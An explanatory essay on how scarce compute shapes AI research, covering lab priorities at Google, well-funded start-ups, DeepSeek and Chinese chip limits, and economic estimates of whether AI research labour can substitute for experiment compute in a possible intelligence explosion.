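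Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers and users against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that its leaders make sure Google DeepMind, the merged laboratory, has what it needs to build leading models. He also acknowledged that the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

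Most of the researchers who described the problem had left Google, and several were running companies that compete with it for staff, so they had reason to emphasise its faults. But Google's reply is compatible with their account, because a process that reliably gives compute to the most important priorities will often deny it to an idea that nobody has yet shown to be important.

Even a very senior researcher can lose compute to another project. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, returned to Google in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal and co-led Gemini's development. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, he left for OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture.

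The timing suggests that the cut may have contributed to his departure but doesn't prove that it did. Google thanked him for his contributions and wished him well in a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Outsiders don't know what his team wanted to test or how much compute it lost, so the cut may have been reasonable.

The same Wall Street Journal report describes wider disagreement over compute at Google. According to people familiar with the matter, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until he became its chairman in August 2026, had expressed frustration that long-term research was getting too little compute.

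### Shortage or priorities

Google had worthwhile uses for more chips than it could get, but it also chose to use some of its chips for other work instead of trials. Pichai acknowledged the shortage, and with more chips Google could have trained the large model in 2024 without pausing the other projects. The decisions about Dai's idea and Shazeer's team were mainly a matter of priorities, since Google had enough chips but gave them to work it considered more important.

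Goldie's experience supports this reading. When she was preparing to leave, Google offered her more compute to stay. The company could evidently find chips for a researcher it wanted to keep, presumably by taking them from other work.

Companies also rent large amounts of compute to their rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for compute between April 2026 and July 2033, an average of about $1.3 billion a month. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, disclosed in its prospectus that it was training its next model, Grok 5, while renting capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). At rental prices, either Google or SpaceX could run a billion-dollar trial every month with the compute it has agreed to supply to Anthropic. It would have to give up the rental income, which may pay for more chips later, but a lack of chips is not the obstacle.

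With more chips, laboratories could test ideas they now reject, but they may give the chips to the projects they already favour if the problem is their priorities rather than a shortage. Anthropic's figures are mildly encouraging, because about 70 percent of the increase in its compute spending between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But the total doesn't show whether any of that money went to speculative ideas.

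Google's priorities most disadvantage ideas that show little benefit at small scale, because a researcher without a promising small-scale result can't easily argue that an idea will improve the next Gemini. Such ideas can go untested for years, even when the compute shortage isn't severe enough to stop research.

When one laboratory gives an idea too little compute, another can still pursue it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier and that Google was giving too little compute to the stages after pretraining. He left in 2024. He seems to have been right about the importance of reinforcement learning, but OpenAI was already pursuing it and released its first reasoning model that September. If Google was slow to back the idea, that probably delayed Google more than the field as a whole.

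## Who else can pay for a large trial

If no large laboratory will back an idea, a researcher can take it to a university, a public computing centre, a start-up or a smaller developer. How large a trial the idea can get there depends mostly on how many chips are available at once. The table uses the trial sizes from the worked example and counts every chip as an H100 used only for the trial.

| Chips | Example | $1 million trial | $10 million trial | $100 million trial | $1 billion trial |
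|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | More than most researchers had in a 2023 survey | 5.7 years | 57 years | 570 years | 5,700 years |
| 120 | What one start-up tried to rent in 2025 | 139 days | 3.8 years | 38 years | 380 years |
| 3,000 | The most that anyone in the 2023 survey had | 6 days | 56 days | 1.5 years | 15 years |
| 20,000 | DeepSeek's reported stock in mid-2026 | 20 hours | 8 days | 83 days | 2.3 years |

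### Universities and public machines

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports how many GPUs, the usual chips for AI training, 229 language-technology researchers could use. Of these researchers, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen had more than 100 each and together had 86 percent of all the GPUs reported. Students reported the fewest. Researchers can probably use more GPUs now than in 2023, but near-frontier experiments have also grown.

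A researcher with eight chips can still do useful work. Eight H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about five weeks. That much compute was enough for most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, but for hardly any of the recent ones. For larger trials, academics need more money or more time. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of pretraining with academic resources, takes its title from this trade-off. Even $100,000 would pay for only one of the thousand first-round trials in the funnel described earlier.

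National supercomputers could let academics run larger trials. Nvidia says it is working with Oracle and Argonne National Laboratory on new AI systems in the United States, and that Los Alamos has chosen its Vera Rubin chips for two machines called Mission and Vision. But public machines serve many fields, and even one with 20,000 H100s would have to run nothing else for nearly three months to finish a single $100 million trial. Public computing therefore seems better suited to many medium-sized trials than to a near-frontier experiment.

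### Start-ups with a new approach

Ordinary start-ups can struggle to get chips even when they have money. The company in the table's second row, backed by the investor Y Combinator, could not find a suitable contract for the 120 GPUs it wanted for a two-month training run, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the run would have cost only about $440,000. Y Combinator has since set up a cluster for its start-ups. Another company, Arcee, had secured capital and compute from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late.

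A few start-ups have raised enough money to run much larger trials of approaches they think the big laboratories have missed. Axios' *New bidding war for AI's biggest brains* reported that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 and raised $1 billion within months. He argues that AI has moved from an age of scaling to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. SSI has said very little about its own idea, but according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever said the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) notes that SSI released no product and gave no public demonstration in its first two years.

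In July 2026, Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to Vera Rubin systems. SSI says this will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever said in Nvidia's announcement (2026) that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up".

Little is known about SSI's finances, and even less about its research. Nvidia did not disclose the size of its investment, which 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) puts at $5 billion, citing Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Estimates of what SSI had raised before then range from $2 billion (The Decoder) to more than $3 billion (The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*) to $7 billion (the data company PitchBook, cited by 凤凰网). Outsiders also don't know how many chips SSI had, so they can't work out the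 size of its next cluster from "tenfold". But $5 billion would buy a cluster like the one in the worked example, which could finish a billion-dollar trial in under six months. SSI has no customers competing for those chips, and only 33 people on LinkedIn listed themselves as working there. It could plausibly pay for a near-frontier experiment in 2027.

This looks like a funnel with outside money. SSI worked for two years on a smaller stock of chips, and Nvidia paid for the next stage after looking at the research in private. The investment is weak evidence that the idea works, though, because Nvidia also gained a customer that had mainly used Google's chips. Few people with an untested idea could get Nvidia to look at it. Sutskever had already helped create AlexNet, an early breakthrough in image recognition, and led research behind OpenAI's first reasoning models.

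Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has been more open about his idea. He believes that models trained to predict the next word or pixel will not become broadly capable agents by themselves. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Its approach is based on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun introduced in 2022. A JEPA model learns to predict an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of every pixel.

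AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (CNA, *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion*). It started with about a dozen employees (The Decoder, *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*) and does not seem to have said how much compute it has. If it spends half the money it raised on compute over three years, it can afford a $10 million trial about every three weeks, or five $100 million trials over the three years. A billion-dollar trial would use up nearly everything it has raised.

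There is little to judge AMI by yet. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that in late May, researchers close to LeCun released papers that supported JEPA's choice of what to predict but also found current models brittle. AMI plans to release its code, so outsiders should be able to check at least some of its later claims.

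Other start-ups may soon have far more compute than AMI. Thinking Machines Lab has an agreement with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical site of that size costs $38 billion up front. The lab says it will use the systems to train frontier models and to help customers adapt AI to their needs. So a start-up can reach frontier scale, but Thinking Machines may have done so by proposing work closer to what the large laboratories already do.

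### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million run

DeepSeek is the usual example of progress without much compute. In early 2025 it became famous for models that rivalled the best American ones, including V3, which it said cost about $5.6 million to train. That figure covers almost 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, or about 57 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It includes only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, all of the R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $46 million.

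DeepSeek had also been collecting chips for years. By 2021 it had at least 10,000 A100s, according to Swanson and Tobin's *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* Those chips could do the work of about 3,300 H100s. V3 is good evidence that a company far smaller than OpenAI could train a strong model, but almost no one in the 2023 survey could have run the trials behind it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has apparently acknowledged the limits of this approach. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang describes minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors at which Liang attributed every difference from American companies, including differences in talent, to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months, and trails the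 American leaders by 12 to 18 months with about a twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are authentic. But Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that he made at least some of them.

The compute gap alone could account for a lag of about that length. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of 20. At Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold cut each year, that takes 20 months. If the developer's own compute also grows fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has, it can match the model in 11 months. DeepSeek's estimate falls between the two. The calculation assumes that the new methods reach DeepSeek, whoever invents them, so it shows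 how a developer short of compute can follow the leaders, but not that it could have built such a model first.

Liang also reportedly said that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters on each token, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding, over $7 billion, on compute. This seems wrong for a single run, since training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $250 million on rented H100s. The claim makes more sense for a company that has to own its cluster. OKDiario reports that Liang estimates the job needs about 50,000 Nvidia GB300s. If each does as much training work as a B200, they would cost about $5.6 billion at Epoch AI's rate for data centers, not counting any trials. American export controls also restrict their sale to China.

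Yet Liang does not think a lack of chips prevents exploratory research. Investors asked him how he divided resources between fairly certain projects and unsolved problems such as continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training. In a translation by The Low Down, he replied that exploratory work takes very few chips and mainly needs ideas, and compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can join. This fits with his complaint about compute if finding an idea takes few chips and scaling it up takes many. But he also said that DeepSeek had many promising ideas for continual learning and had not made any of them work. Until one works, he can't know whether a small trial would have shown its value.

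Compute isn't DeepSeek's only constraint either. Liang said that half of its core researchers were labelling data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast this work could expand.

### Chinese laboratories under tighter limits

Some Chinese developers have made up for scarce compute by training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project in which university researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The American laboratories had already paid for the experiments behind their models' answers, so a Chinese model's low cost can greatly understate what it cost to discover the methods.

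An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may show more clearly what a chip shortage does. It requires Chinese companies to get a licence to use overseas clusters larger than roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A cluster just under that size could finish a $1 million trial in about three weeks but would need seven months for a $10 million one. The rule therefore leaves small tests largely unaffected but makes anything near the frontier impractical without a licence or another source of chips.

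Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. That would seriously slow its progress without stopping it. However, the forecast comes from one unnamed person, and American companies were making distillation harder at the same time. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to slow the later training stages behind intermediate releases, and limits on remote compute to hinder the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

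Chinese chips have not yet fully replaced Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers for a new flagship model, found the results inadequate, and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*.

### Concentration and the variety of ideas

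One view is that good ideas go untested because so few organisations can pay for a large trial. Suppose the world spends $3 billion a year on large trials of unproven ideas, and any one laboratory has a 10 percent chance of backing a particular good idea that looks poor at small scale. The chance that at least one laboratory backs the idea is 27 percent if three share the money and 96 percent if thirty do. The real benefit of having thirty would be smaller, because managers who read the same papers and hire from one another tend to reject the same ideas.

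But thirty laboratories would have only $100 million each, so none could run a billion-dollar trial. Spreading compute more widely helps ideas that need a medium-sized trial but makes it harder to test those that need a near-frontier one. Liang similarly complained that too many companies in China are building the same kind of model with thinly spread resources, compared with only about three in the United States.

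The opposing view is that the number of rich laboratories matters much less, because an outsider can show that an idea works in a small model, publish it, and leave the expensive trial to a laboratory with enough chips. Muon, for example, was tested in public speed contests and later used to train Kimi K2. An outsider's result can also change a laboratory's decision. As in the previous section's two-stage example, a positive result from a $10 million trial can be enough to justify a billion-dollar one. If someone else has already published that result, the laboratory doesn't have to pay for the first stage.

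However, few outsiders can afford a $10 million trial, and a $10,000 one is less convincing. Secrecy makes it even less convincing, because leading laboratories rarely publish their recipes and an academic has to compare a new method with an older public one. Wen and colleagues showed how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a new optimizer's gains. A laboratory that sees a twofold gain over a public recipe may reasonably suspect that its own recipe already achieves most of that gain.

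The chip shortage also makes it harder for a published idea to get a large trial. The idea still needs a sponsor inside a laboratory, where it competes for compute with the staff's own proposals, and at Google even senior researchers have lost that competition. An idea with a clear small-scale result probably won't be delayed for long, since several laboratories can read the paper and any of them can try it. Publication does little for an idea that shows no benefit until it is tested at large scale. Its best hope is a backer like Nvidia, which will pay for a large trial on the strength of private results and a famous name. If SSI's large trial fails, outsiders may never learn what it tried, and another company could spend the same money testing the same idea.

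## Whether more thinking can replace more testing

A laboratory that can't get more compute for tests can try to learn more from the ones it runs, by thinking harder about which ideas to test and designing each test more carefully. There are too few human researchers to take this very far, but AI systems have begun to share the work. Anthropic says AI systems did about a quarter of this work there in August 2026, with only high-level supervision.

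AI could eventually supply an enormous amount of research labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, expert-level AI on OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. Even a tenth of that would be far more than the thousands of researchers a leading laboratory employs. But if trials limit the pace of progress, most of that labour would be wasted.

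### A formula with a ceiling

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements if a shortage of one limits what more of the other can add. Economists often use a formula that covers both cases:

*R* = (α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is the pace of research progress, *L* is research labour and *E* is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of its present value, so all three start at 1. The weight α is between 0 and 1. If it is one half, 1 percent more labour raises *R* as much today as 1 percent more compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually report as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and complements if σ is below 1 (ρ is negative).

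Suppose ρ is negative and labour grows without limit while experiment compute stays fixed. A negative power of a huge number is almost zero, so the labour term disappears and leaves

*R* → ((1 − α)*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × *E*

No amount of labour can overcome this limit. The table shows the pace of progress as a multiple of today's, with α at one half and experiment compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
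|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the results range only from 1.8 to 3.2, so ρ is hard to estimate from ordinary growth in research staff. With a thousand times the labour, they range from 2 to 32.

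Under the same formula, a laboratory that lost half its experiment compute would need 2.2 times its present labour to keep up its pace if ρ is −0.2, and 2.9 times if ρ is −0.5. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour would be enough. Using AI researchers makes this trade-off harder because they need chips too. The ceiling is proportional to *E*, so a laboratory that moved half its experiment chips to running AI researchers would halve its ceiling.

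### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Nobody can observe how fast these laboratories would have progressed with a different mix of inputs, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what they bought as prices changed. If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies that

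ln(*E*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent.

Their data had 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and 11 were for DeepMind. For labour, they used headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which don't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using. They added up training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending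 in 2024.

When they counted all research compute as *E*, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 when they simulated errors in the data. With α at one half, this σ implies that a thousand times the labour would make progress about 330 times as fast.

Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead:

*E* = *x* × (research compute ÷ training compute)

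Here *x* is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, *x* is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulations. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments. Even at the top of a rough 95 percent range, about 0.72, the pace could rise to at most six times today's.

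An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of computation falls to a tenth. A laboratory keeps the same staff and buys a hundred times as much research compute. Compute per employee has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's largest training run also uses a hundred times as much compute as before. The laboratory can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. The number of these experiments per employee hasn't changed despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

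Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The table gives σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Counting all research compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
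| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 in the first column is on the other side of the line between substitutes and complements, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show which side it is on. The second column looks more consistent partly because of how they built the data. They set research compute at a third of training compute, so every laboratory has the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, and research compute cancels out of the calculation. The estimate reflects only whether laboratories with a given amount of training compute had fewer employees when labour was relatively expensive.

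Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The ratio is also doubtful. Final runs of released models made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so much of what OpenAI counted as training was probably trials. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ, but one that grew or shrank over time would.

The paper does not settle on either version. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

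The choice matters most if AI takes over the research. Whitfill and Wu model the quality of algorithms, *A*, as

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ*R*^λ

θ is a constant, φ describes how the difficulty of finding new ideas changes as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows with *A*. If σ is above 1, *R* grows too, and progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, *R* reaches its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then produce the same explosion without any help from AI.

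### The case against a hard ceiling

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. In a reply published by Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. He argues that ρ is probably higher in AI research.

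Economists often estimated those figures from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might still need trials to learn which new ways of working are reliable, so reorganising could take longer than the thinking alone.

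The economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster, which is already slightly above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, so the guess and that value of ρ can't both be right. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it collected guesses from so few people.

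Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He infers from this that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The inference depends almost entirely on his intuition about the maximum speed-up, though he developed that intuition by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up.

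Chan and colleagues argue for large gains with a different thought experiment. They expect that progress would slow dramatically if human researchers were ten times fewer or slower, which suggests that more researchers would speed it up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if ρ is −0.5, a tenfold cut in labour reduces progress to 23 percent of today's pace, but a thousandfold increase in labour raises that pace less than fourfold.

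The history of spending offers a better argument. Experiment compute has grown much faster than research staff, so if the two were strong complements, laboratories would have far more compute than their staff could use. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and a laboratory originally split its research budget evenly between compute and staff. After a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher, compute should take only about 2 percent of the budget. Laboratories instead spend more on compute than on staff and still complain of shortages. This makes a low ceiling hard to believe if *E* means raw compute, but it is much weaker evidence if *E* means near-frontier experiments, because those have grown in size too.

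### Have near-frontier experiments become scarcer?

Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many trials of models with a given level of ability. Both inputs in the formula would then grow as AI improves, and progress could keep accelerating if φ + λ were greater than 1, even if the inputs were complements. Sceptics answer that a laboratory will use the more efficient algorithms to train a stronger frontier model, and the number of trials it can run at, say, 1 percent of the frontier model's compute will stay the same.

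Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale. He also argues that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

The strongest answer to this second reply is that the world's total may not matter, because each laboratory could have kept up its own number of experiments by spending more. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on a final model and $500,000 on trials a thousandth of the model's size. At $1,000 each, it can run 500 trials. If it later spends $100 million on a model and $50 million on trials, it can still run 500, although each now costs $100,000. Experiments may still have become scarcer across the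 field, because fewer organisations can afford them and those that run them share less of what they learn.

Davidson's argument therefore holds only if the number of near-frontier experiments fell, while Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes that it stayed constant at each laboratory. Neither Davidson nor Whitfill and Wu had data on this number. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute, excluding the final training runs of released models. That would have paid for up to 900 experiments, each a hundredth the size of a $500 million training run, so OpenAI at least was not severely short of them. Without similar figures for earlier years, nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the number was rising or falling.

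Even if the ratio of research compute to training compute were proven to have fallen, there would be another possible explanation for continued progress. Each small trial may have become more informative as researchers learned to fit scaling laws and to transfer settings from small models to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this would mean that *x* rose. Progress would then slow if *x* stopped rising.

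### Getting more from each trial

Davidson expects a high ceiling partly because there are practical ways to spend less on trials. The first is to select ideas better before testing them. In the funnel described earlier, testing a thousand ideas at $10 million each costs $10 billion. If researchers could pick the most promising hundred in advance, testing them would cost $1 billion, and thinking would have replaced $9 billion of compute. This works only if few of the good ideas are among the 900 they reject. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work in some situations, but Hugging Face's experience shows how often sensible human predictions fail.

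Researchers can also design experiments so that each run helps measure several changes at once. For example, a team can measure the effects of seven changes in eight runs by combining them so that each change is present in four runs and absent from the other four. Testing one change at a time would take 32 runs to measure every effect as precisely, with four runs for each change and four without any. But the eight-run design assumes that the effect of each change doesn't depend on the others, and in training it often does, as the ablations described earlier showed.

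Stopping bad trials early saves compute without requiring that assumption. If researchers can abandon four out of five trials after a quarter of the planned compute, the average trial uses 40 percent of the planned compute, and they can test 2.5 times as many ideas on the same budget. Some good methods start slowly and could be abandoned by mistake, though fitted curves like those of Khatri and colleagues reduce this risk.

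Smaller tests could save the most compute. If trials at a thousandth of frontier scale can replace trials at a hundredth, the same compute can run ten times as many. Together with the fourfold saving from better design and the 2.5-fold saving from early stopping, this would make experiment compute a hundred times as productive. That is equivalent to multiplying *E* by 100 in the production function, so the ceiling rises a hundredfold. Even if ρ is −1, the ceiling would be 200 times today's pace instead of 2.

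These savings are unlikely to multiply so neatly, and laboratories already make some of them. There is also a limit to how much they can save. The sceptic in Davidson's account accepts that AI researchers could use experiment compute a bit more efficiently, but expects progress to slow once they have fully optimised their experiments, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and take more testing. None of the savings helps much with an idea that shows no benefit until it is near frontier scale. Thinking can replace testing for such an idea only if it produces a theory of which benefits will grow with scale, and researchers would still have to check that theory on some large runs.

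Davidson also suggests that AI developers need only one way to improve models without expensive trials. They could improve the software that lets a model use tools, or train it on data that earlier models generated. If one of these methods improved models enough, a bottleneck on the others would matter less. But nobody knows how much these methods can improve models, and a laboratory that abandons its most productive kind of research because trials are too expensive may still progress more slowly.

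After weighing all this, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He thinks the value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 would make little difference in the early stages. But under the formula, multiplying labour by 1,000 makes progress 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, so the difference would be large well before progress reached its ceiling.

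### Slowing down without a ceiling

More than a year later, Chan and colleagues judge the evidence on compute bottlenecks to be "mixed". The group includes Davidson, along with academics and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They read Whitfill and Wu's results as suggesting that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments do. Small trials may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small trials and might learn to do it better.

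The main estimate of acceleration in their paper leaves this problem out. It uses *r*, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

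Fixed compute could prevent this even without a hard ceiling. At ρ = 0, the production function becomes *R* = *L*^α × *E*^(1 − α). If *E* is fixed, doubling labour produces only α doublings of research effort, so *r* must be multiplied by α. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, α is then about one third. The central estimates of *r* fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. Only the highest upper bound among the 90 percent intervals would stay above 1, falling from 3.2 to just over 1.

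Davidson disagrees and thinks the returns at ρ = 0 are comfortably high enough for an explosion. The reduction in *r* also disappears if better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more useful trials. So the result again depends on whether useful trials have to grow with the frontier.

Tadepalli's own model is about how much research labour AI can supply. For progress to keep accelerating, the share of research tasks AI can do has to rise fast enough, and the compute it needs to do them has to fall fast enough, since a fixed stock of chips could not otherwise support a growing workforce. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with growth rates drawn from published ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The compute needed to run AI researchers was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

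The model does not include experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His main estimate leaves little room for another constraint. In it, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration. If research input includes experiment compute, it grows about 3.2-fold a year, and the ratio falls to 0.8.

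Whitfill has not treated his own earlier estimates as decisive. In a note published by METR (2026), he and a co-author list experiments, data, and the compute for training and running models among the possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. In one possible design, many teams would try to improve the same training recipe, with randomly assigned amounts of labour and experiment compute. The amounts would have to vary a lot to distinguish between plausible values of ρ. Ten times the labour should speed up progress 2.3-fold if ρ is −0.5 and 2.8-fold if it is −0.2, and ordinary differences between teams could easily hide that gap. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted speed-ups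 are 3.3-fold and 6.0-fold.

An organisation could give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another, which few could do with people. But the agents might duplicate one another's work, which would make extra labour look less useful for reasons unrelated to compute. Repeating the comparison with extra compute and fixed labour would help to separate this effect from that of limited compute.

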